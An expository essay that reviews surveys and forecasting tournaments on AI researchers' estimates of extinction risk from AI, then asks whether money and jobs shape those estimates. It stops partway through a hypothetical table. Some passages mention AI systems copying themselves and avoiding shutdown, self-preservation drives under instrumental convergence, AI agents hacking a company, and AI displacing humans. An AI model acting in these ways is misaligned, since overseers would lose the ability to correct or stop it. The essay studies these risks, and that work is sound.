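Several teams have surveyed hundreds or thousands of AI researchers, which shows more about what the field believes than the views of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun do. The headline results seem to contradict one another. In one survey, more than half of AI researchers gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. In another, only 3.4% named existential risk as their main worry. In a forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%.

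Some of these gaps come from the wording of the questions, and some from who answered them. The gap between experts and superforecasters is a real disagreement, and neither long discussion nor later events have settled it.

### Asking researchers for a probability

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They had working addresses for 18,459 people and offered each $50 to take part. In the invitation, they said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. Of those contacted, 2,778 (15%) answered.

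Nearly all respondents answered a question about AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They had to assume that such AI would exist at some point, then divide 100% probability among five possible outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean was 9%. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

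Respondents also received one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". None of the questions required them to assume anything about future AI.

| What respondents estimated | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, if AI can do every task | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
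| People's inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The figure in the third row is higher than the one in the second. It should be lower, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The reason may be that people often find a specific story more believable than a general claim that includes it.

The jump in the median from 5% to 10% reflects only a small difference in responses. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median moves from 5% to 10% as soon as slightly more than half of them say 10% or more. The shares who did so, 47% and 51%, are close enough that chance could explain the difference. The last column is therefore a better guide than the medians. It shows that, whatever the wording, between about two fifths and half of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance to something as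 bad as extinction.

The median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. A different team asked researchers the same question in 2019 and got a median of 2%. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date respondents gave for AI that can do every task moved from 2060 to 2047, yet the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%.

Katja Grace ran the survey again in 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which she published in October 2025, she still described the results as "coming soon".

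### Asking researchers for their main worry

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, object to asking researchers for probabilities. They think the practice treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. In the summer of 2024, they asked an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

The survey team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers on a preprint server, including scientists in other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it. About 7.6% began the survey, and the team analyzed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. The team sorted the 3,718 written answers to the open question into categories.

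Existential risk appeared in 3.4% of answers, but no worry was very common. The most common was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). The team separately counted several categories closely related to existential risk, including alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). One answer in the last category was "eventual disempowerment of humans", which Grace would have counted with extinction. Together with existential risk, these categories cover at most 12% of answers, since one answer could fall into as many as three categories.

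Among the same researchers, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. In a survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%.

These results are compatible with a median risk estimate of 5%. Suppose each of 100 researchers thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 90% chance of filling politics with false information. All 100 will say 5% if a survey asks how likely extinction is, but nearly all may say misinformation if it asks what worries them most. Newspapers could report either that researchers see a 5% risk of extinction or that hardly any of them worry about it.

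Grace's team asked respondents how much concern 11 possible harms deserved over the next 30 years. False information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. More than half of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research, a view that a researcher can hold while still giving extinction a 5% chance.

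Still, oddly few people name extinction as their main worry. A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, far more than most of the other harms on the list could cause. Researchers, like many people, may not weigh small chances of enormous losses this way. They may also not fully believe the 5%. Neither survey can distinguish between these explanations, because neither collected both a probability and a main worry from the same people.

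O'Donovan and colleagues' data don't quite support their conclusion that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. In their survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, although the team didn't define AGI. The answers to the open question show which dangers researchers think of first, but not which ones they have ruled out.

### Who didn't answer

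About 85% of the people Grace's team contacted didn't take part. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results would overstate how worried the field is, a problem called *non-response bias*.

At least one skeptic, Thomas Dietterich, declined to take the survey because of its questions. Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She also pointed out that Grace had left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

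It is easy to work out how much bias would matter. About 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If these people were likelier to respond than everyone else, the true share among all researchers would be lower:

| How likely worried researchers were to respond, compared with others | True share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 58% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 48% |
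| Twice as likely | 41% |
| 5 times as likely | 22% |

The true median would therefore be below 5% if the bias were even fairly modest. But even if the bias were extreme, more than a fifth of published AI researchers would give at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. The survey is good evidence that this view is common, but weaker evidence that it is typical.

Grace has several reasons to think the bias is small. The invitation didn't mention risk, so most people couldn't have known the survey would ask about extinction. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, and many of them probably left before the page that first mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed safety researchers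 can't have been a large part of the sample.

She also found that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, but those who did gave higher risk estimates, so their underrepresentation would have lowered the risk figures. Women were also less likely to respond. They tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, so their underrepresentation probably raised the risk figures, though the effect should be small because only about a tenth of the researchers were women.

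Her best evidence comes from respondents who had barely thought about the subject. Some couldn't remember ever considering the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and others had only discussed them a few times. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. These respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey to spread alarm about AI, so the overall median doesn't depend on activists.

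The London survey is more exposed to this problem because its response rate was much lower, it offered no payment, and the team left out a fifth of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that their respondents are unlikely to represent the field perfectly.

### What a respondent means by 5%

The answers from people who had barely thought about the subject help Grace against one criticism but expose her to another, that someone who has never considered a question has little to base a number on. By "5%", such a person may just mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

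An experiment with the general public makes this worry more serious. When researchers asked college graduates to estimate the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, the median answer was 5%. They then gave people from the same sample some examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to about 1 in 15 million.

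Grace doubts that AI researchers make the same mistake. Someone who meant one in a million but felt obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they all meant a tiny probability. If thinking harder about small probabilities lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about AI's effects should have given the lowest figures, but they gave somewhat higher ones than other respondents.

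These are good arguments that respondents didn't mistype, but they don't show what the same people would have said if asked for odds. In an online discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant expected the effect to be weaker among experts, who already had views on the subject, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Another agreed but pointed out that a drop much smaller than a millionfold would still be large. If superforecasters' answers fell only a thousandfold, their 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000. Someone could easily test this by asking half of the next survey's respondents for odds.

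### Funders and leading questions

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for Grace's survey. AI Impacts has also received money from groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and regards AI as a major threat to humanity. Critics suspect this funding influenced the survey's questions.

In the *FAQ*, AI Impacts says that money for such work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please any particular funder. Grace adds that it would be weird to spend $100,000 paying respondents to reduce bias and then feel obliged to the funders to put the bias back. This is a reasonable answer to the charge of rigging, but it doesn't address the milder complaint that an organization interested in extinction chose to ask about it. Grace accepts that other topics matter, but thinks there should be at least one survey on extinction.

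Some complaints about wording are weaker than they look. Dietterich objected that respondents had to assume that AI will one day outperform people at everything. The question with five outcomes did require that assumption, but the three questions about extinction didn't, and their medians were just as high or higher. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam later regretted taking the survey, partly because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. But one version did specify a cause, people's inability to control AI, and it got the highest answers.

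Wording had far larger effects on other questions. Grace's team asked some respondents when AI could do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans, and others when it could do every *occupation*. The forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though the two milestones are nearly the same. The risk estimates look stable by comparison, but nobody has checked whether they would change under such different wording.

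Dietterich's remaining objection is that most respondents weren't doing a careful risk analysis, and nobody asked them to defend their numbers. Grace largely agrees and says readers should treat the results as rough estimates. She still thinks they are useful because people had often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried, and the survey shows otherwise. She adds that governments have to guess anyway, since a decision to regulate a technology or leave it alone depends on a guess about how dangerous it is.

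### Forecasters who had to give reasons

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament met part of Dietterich's objection. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on various threats to humanity. They made their own forecasts, argued about them in teams, revised them and wrote out their reasons. The institute and Rose Hadshar report these medians for AI:

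| Event | About 30 AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
| The same, by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| The same, by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' 3% is close to the 5% in Grace's survey, especially since her question also covered permanent disempowerment. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk is about an eighth of the experts'.

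Different views about when AGI will arrive explain part of the gap between experts and superforecasters, but not most of it. In a follow-up survey, participants re-estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, this time assuming that AGI would exist by 2070. The experts who answered raised their estimate from 2% to 6%, and the superforecasters raised theirs from 0.225% to 1%. The experts' estimate was still six times as high, so the two groups mainly disagree about how dangerous AGI would be.

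Selection may also have contributed. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already worry about AI risk are more likely to attend these events, and those who attend hear a lot about it.

The organizers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so on long-range questions they rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of AI experts, the median estimate for extinction was only 0.24%, though this group had just five people. These results are weak evidence about the risk itself, because knowing what other forecasters think may have little to do with knowing what AI will do. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting one another, and they are a fairly small community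 whose members often discuss forecasts together.

### Who has been right so far

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organizers compared these answers with the forecasts. Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On four measures of AI progress, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%.

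The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Experts may tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, which would have made their forecasts more accurate in AI and less accurate in hydrogen. Their record on AI is therefore not enough to conclude that they are also right about extinction.

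Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simple rules, such as assuming that nothing would change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, which is a reason to prefer a panel's median to any one member's opinion.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their beliefs about any of the long-range risks. An outsider therefore can't yet use these track records to decide whose p(doom) to trust.

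Even waiting until 2100 might not show which group gave the better estimate. The experts put humanity's chance of surviving until then at 97%, and the superforecasters put it at 99.62%. If humanity does survive, the likelihood ratio in the superforecasters' favor is only 1.03, so someone who had trusted both groups equally should be 50.7% confident that the superforecasters' estimate was better.

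### Eight weeks of argument

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested whether the groups disagreed because they hadn't listened to each other properly. They brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't for eight weeks in the spring of 2023. The worried participants were all experts, recommended by Open Philanthropy staff and others in effective altruism. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters.

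The participants read background material, held video calls and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31. At the start, the worried group put the chance that AI would cause extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization by 2100 at 25%, and the skeptics put it at 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Events outside the discussion caused some of that small change. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay attention after GPT-4 came out.

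The two sides could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

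The two groups disagreed because they had different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery at 40%, and the skeptics put it at 30%.

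One of the best tests the 22 participants found was whether independent evaluators would report by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even so, the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the skeptics and the rest. The skeptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behavior would change their views more than theory would. OpenAI's agents have since hacked Hugging Face, so it would be worth asking the same people again.

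### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer panels have asked about other kinds of disaster, which makes their results easy to misread. LEAP, the regular survey cited earlier for its AGI forecasts, began with 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In May and June 2026, its organizers asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the same threshold as in the tournament. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

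| Catastrophe happens by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Quoting the 10% alone leaves out that it assumes rapid progress. An expert who accepted both figures for 2100, and thought rapid progress 30% likely and slow progress 70% likely, would put the overall risk at 4.4%. Readers should be careful about where they get the probability of rapid progress. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct its first report on the panel because the report had misdescribed a question about these scenarios. The question had asked people to predict what the panel would later say about the pace of progress, not how likely each scenario was.

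Even the rapid-progress figure is slightly below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without any condition, although AI had since advanced faster than they expected. A likely reason for the lower figure is that LEAP's organizers recruited a much broader group.

The panel also estimated the chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster by 2050, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. The superforecasters' doubts are therefore about harm on the scale of extinction, not the dangers of AI in general.

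Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report figures that sound far more alarming. Late in 2025, they ran a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous estimates over several rounds and can revise them after seeing one another's reasons. The 272 participants gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing "catastrophic" harm by 2030 if governments and companies take no extra precautions. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

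But "catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy or privacy. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. LEAP's threshold is about 800 million deaths, so the two studies measure different things.

Saeri and colleagues also report averages, which a few very high answers can pull up. If nine experts say 2% and one says 90%, the median is 2% but the average is almost 11%. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to combine the 18 figures into an overall risk. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would make at least one catastrophe 85% likely, but many of these catastrophes would probably happen together or not at all.

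The order changed when members of the same panel chose the three risks that concerned them most. Relying too much on AI ranked eighth of the 24 risks as a top concern but twentieth for severity. This may be partly because the experts rated severity only for risks in their own areas but could choose any risk as a concern. Still, it is more evidence that the risks people worry about most aren't always the ones they rate as most severe.

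The highest figures come from people who work on these dangers full time. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25%, with a range of 5% to 95%. The question wasn't limited to AI, and one participant who put extinction below 10% thought permanent disempowerment much more likely. The organizers had invited people who already considered such risks important enough to work on, so the estimates may be well informed but can't show what AI researchers in general believe.

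### Using estimates that disagree

An outsider who can't tell whether the tournament's experts or its superforecasters are right can average their estimates, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is to be the better one. If she gives each group a 50% chance, her own figure for extinction by 2100 should be the average of the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, or about 1.7%. Even a modest chance that the higher number is right adds a lot to the average. To get below 0.5%, she would have to be more than 95% confident in the superforecasters.

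Scott Aaronson would accept a 2% risk in exchange for advanced AI. The superforecasters' figure is well below that limit and the experts' is above it, so whether he should support building such AI depends on which group he believes. He would have to oppose it once he was more than about 62% confident that the experts' figure, rather than the superforecasters', was right.

For a smaller decision, such as where to spend a little more money on safety, the choice of risk estimate hardly matters. When the tournament's organizers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among threats to humanity, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share of each. A skeptic in the later discussions wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

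## Whether risk estimates differ with what people stand to gain

If money and careers shape what researchers say about AI's risks, people who stand to gain different things should give different answers. Surveys have found only small differences between the answers of researchers at companies and at universities. Safety researchers are much more worried than either group, but their worry may be why they chose to work on safety.

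Experiments outside AI show that even a small, newly acquired stake can change the judgment of honest people. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of AI researchers' risk estimates.

### Companies and universities

In a 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers in firms were more likely than others to think that the public is too worried about AI. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7%, compared with 4% elsewhere). A critic who thinks company salaries make people complacent would have predicted the first result, but probably not the second.

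Rules on training data affect AI companies' finances more directly. Among industry researchers, 43% said that AI companies should need explicit permission to train on someone's text or images, compared with 47% of academics. The gap is small enough to be due to chance.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey has figures on catastrophe itself. Grace and colleagues give these median probabilities for the long-run effect of AI that outperforms people at every task:

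| Outcome for humanity | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 5% |

Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about the benefits and no less worried about the worst outcome. When asked directly about the chance of extinction, both groups gave a median estimate of 5%.

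Two groups can have the same median and still differ in their estimates, because many people answer in round numbers. If 30% of industry researchers and 45% of academics gave at least a 10% chance of disaster, both medians could still be 5%. "Industry" also includes people at banks and carmakers, who have much less at stake in AI than someone with shares in a frontier lab. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, so the survey may have missed some of their views.

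Murphy and colleagues made a finer comparison using LEAP, the regular forecasting panel. They divided its experts into 76 people from the AI industry, 76 computer scientists, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, then compared every pair of groups on each forecast clearly relevant to AI progress. They found a significant difference in 32 of the 408 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 20. They found no systematic support for the popular idea that company employees expect fast progress and economists expect slow progress.

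Those forecasts were about things like self-driving taxis and electricity use, so two colleagues could agree on all of them and still disagree about extinction. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about an AI catastrophe in 2026, its summary gave one median for all the experts. Separate medians for each group would be useful and easy to add.

The panel also has few people with very large stakes. Only 20 of its 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Staff of leading labs made up 18% of the experts invited but 8% of those who responded, while the share with ties to effective altruism rose from 14% to 28%. Murphy and colleagues gave the underrepresented groups more weight, and the results barely changed. But weighting assumes that the lab employees who responded think like those who didn't, so it can't correct the results if the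 employees with the most to lose stayed away.

### Field's survey of 111 experts

Safety researchers have the stake that is easiest to see, since their field exists because people think AI is dangerous. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) compared them with other AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. About 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry, 9% worked on AI safety and 8% did something else.

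Participants first said how well they knew eight technical terms, four from ordinary machine learning and four from safety research. They then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field had based the statements on objections that AI experts raised in 42 earlier interviews. These are the average ratings for six of them:

| Statement | Safety | Academia | Industry |
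|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

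Industry staff were a little more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the gap of 0.3 points could easily be due to chance. The gap between safety researchers and academics was 1.7 points. Industry staff were the least inclined to think that safety work wastes time, which counts against the idea that their employers have taught them to resent it.

The groups were tiny, however, with apparently just 7 safety researchers and 14 industry staff. These counts are inferred from the averages, which are all multiples of 1/7 in the safety column and 1/14 in the industry column. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study, so they may share views that other safety researchers don't.

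Field's main finding is that the people least familiar with safety research were the least concerned. Of all participants, 63% knew no more than the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as avoiding being switched off. The figure was 58% for "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

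There is only weak evidence for Field's suggestion that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research, though it may be true. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. A handful of very worried safety researchers who know the term could produce much of this correlation. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety.

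Some participants may have known the argument for instrumental convergence without knowing the term. About half agreed that advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what the argument predicts.

In the same study, Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short passages to read, then asked for the nine ratings again. Three passages warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Views moved slightly toward concern, but not enough to rule out chance. If ignorance were the main cause of skepticism, one might expect a good summary of the argument to change views more. But the passages took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people got past this stage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

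The much larger AI Impacts survey is a poor check on Field's finding, because two of its tables contradict each other. In one, 71% of people who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. In the other, the median for people who had thought more was 5%. If the first table were right, that median would be above 10%.

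### Why people in different jobs would disagree anyway

Suppose 100 researchers put the risk of extinction at 20% and another 100 put it at 2%. If 80 from the first group and 20 from the second take safety jobs, and everyone else builds products, the average estimate will be 16.4% among safety staff and 5.6% among product staff, even though nobody has changed their mind.

Now suppose that all 200 started with an estimate of 11%, and that their jobs then raised the safety staff's average to 16.4% and lowered the product staff's to 5.6%. A survey taken afterwards would find the same two averages, so it couldn't show whether the jobs had influenced anyone.

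Differences in what people know could produce the same gap in risk estimates. A safety researcher spends the week looking for ways to make a model misbehave, while a product engineer sees it help thousands of customers. Both could reason well from what they see and still reach different conclusions about risk.

Selection can be very strong even when people are choosing something much smaller than a career. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the questions both before and after the talk.

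Before Soares spoke, the Harvard audience's median answer for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in the 2023 survey. The wording was nearly the same, except that the Harvard audience had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers. They also chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and AI had advanced a great deal between the two polls.

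Another question used the same wording as earlier polls. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Rising concern since those polls may explain part of the gap, but most of it probably reflects who chose to attend, since people who don't think AI will kill everyone rarely go to a talk arguing that it will.

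The event had a much smaller effect. The average risk estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% after a 13-minute talk, a longer conversation in which Greg Kestin raised counterarguments, and audience questions. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the 10 self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. Soares gave the talk and is an author of the study, but the most important result here is the audience's opinion before he began.

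Selection by belief is probably weaker among employees than it was in the lecture audience, because interest in the subject is almost the only reason to attend a lecture, while a job also offers a salary, colleagues and a place to live. But a job could influence beliefs more than the talk did, because it lasts for years rather than an hour.

The Harvard audience also didn't show Field's pattern. Before the talk, people who had heard a lot about AI risk gave much the same estimates as those who had heard little. The few who came to this event knowing little about the subject were worried, though most people who know little about it may not be.

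### Experiments that assign people a side

Assigning stakes at random can separate the effect of a stake on people's judgment from the effect of who chooses that stake. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) did this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from their case files, with some randomly chosen to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense.

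The experts scored each offender on two standard scales. One measures psychopathy and requires judgments about traits such as lack of remorse. The other estimates the risk of another sexual offense, mostly from facts such as age and past convictions. Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them gave higher scores than those who thought the defense had. The largest difference on the psychopathy scale was about 0.85 standard deviations for one offender, so the average prosecution expert scored that offender higher than about 80% of the defense experts did. The largest difference on the more factual risk scale was about half as big.

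These forensic experts had no financial stake in the outcome and were following detailed scoring manuals. Researchers have no manual for estimating p(doom), so loyalty could affect their answers even more. But the forensic experts knew which answer would help their side, while an AI employee's stakes can raise or lower their estimate.

The effect is probably much smaller among AI researchers. If their risk estimates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a shift of 0.85 standard deviations would be 17 points, and no survey has found a gap close to that between companies and universities. Selection could be hiding a larger effect, though, because some labs attract people who are unusually worried about AI. If working there made them less worried, they could end up with the same estimates as academics.

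Even a stake of a few dollars can affect people's judgment. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) describe experiments based on a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. In each pair of participants, one played the motorcyclist and the other played the driver, and both read the same 27 pages of evidence. Before trying to agree on a settlement, each privately guessed what the judge had awarded and earned a bonus for a good guess.

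When participants learned their roles before reading the evidence, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged about $18,600 higher than the drivers', and 28% of negotiations failed. When they learned their roles afterwards, the gap was about $6,900, and 6% of negotiations failed. The participants had a reason to guess accurately, so the bias seems to have come mainly from how they read the evidence once they knew their roles.

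This experiment is the most relevant to frontier labs, because a researcher who joins one at 25 may be an employee and shareholder for the next decade as she reads new evidence about AI. If the result applies to the labs, the estimate she made before the company offered her a job is less likely to reflect her stake than her later ones, but it will also be out of date.

Warning participants about the bias did not reduce it. They expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. But when the experimenters asked them to list the weaknesses in their own case, the share of negotiations that failed fell from 35% to 4%. A lab could easily copy this by having staff write the best argument against releasing a model before they vote on its release. Nobody knows whether the exercise would work with millions of dollars at stake.

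Besides money, having to argue for a position can affect what people believe. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied international debating competitions, which assign speakers a side at random. Debaters became more likely to believe factual claims that favored their side. The effect persisted after they had heard opposing arguments for an hour, and also when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger. Lab employees who regularly have to defend their company's strategy to friends or reporters might come to believe in it more for the same reason.

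### Industry funding and disclosure

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on what happens when a company pays for research on its own product. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), published by the Cochrane network of medical reviewers, covers 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-funded studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favorable conclusion. If 50 of 100 independent studies reached a favorable conclusion, about 67 of 100 company-funded ones would.

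The company-funded studies generally did as well as the others on standard quality checks, and slightly better on one. Companies can still get favorable results by comparing their drug with a weak rival or by leaving disappointing studies unpublished. They may also choose to test drugs that are more likely to work. Because funding wasn't assigned at random, the reviewers couldn't fully separate the companies' influence on the results from their choice of drugs.

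The review is more relevant to a lab's safety tests than to its employees' p(doom). A company that decides which dangers to test for, how hard to look and what to publish can make a model seem safe without anyone falsifying a result. But AI labs also publish alarming results about their own models, which drug companies seldom do by choice. So the 34% is a reason to want outside testers, but it can't be used to estimate how much labs' own tests overstate the safety of their models.

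Disclosure is the usual remedy for conflicts of interest, but it can make matters worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance and estimated its value, with a suggestion from an adviser who could examine the jar closely.

| How the experimenters paid the adviser | Average suggestion |
|---|---|
| More if the estimate was accurate | $16.48 |
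| More if the estimate was high, and the estimator didn't know | $20.16 |
| More if the estimate was high, and the estimator knew | $24.16 |

Disclosure led the advisers to exaggerate more. They may have felt that it was acceptable to mislead people who had been warned, or that they had to exaggerate to offset the discount they expected. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, and made worse estimates than those who hadn't been warned.

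Those estimators knew that the advice was likely to be too high. When an Anthropic employee mentions owning shares before discussing extinction, listeners don't know whether to adjust her risk estimate up or down. Disclosure may still help if it leads people to avoid conflicts of interest. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict were more likely to avoid it when they would have to disclose it. If a lab offered its safety evaluators a choice between cash and shares and published each person's choice, more of them might likewise choose cash.

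### Studies that would separate influence from selection

The most useful study would ask the same researchers for their risk estimates before and after they change employers. Imagine that one group joins frontier labs and a similar group considers it but stays at universities:

| Average risk estimate | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined a lab | 15% | 11% | −4 points |
| Stayed at a university | 12% | 11% | −1 point |

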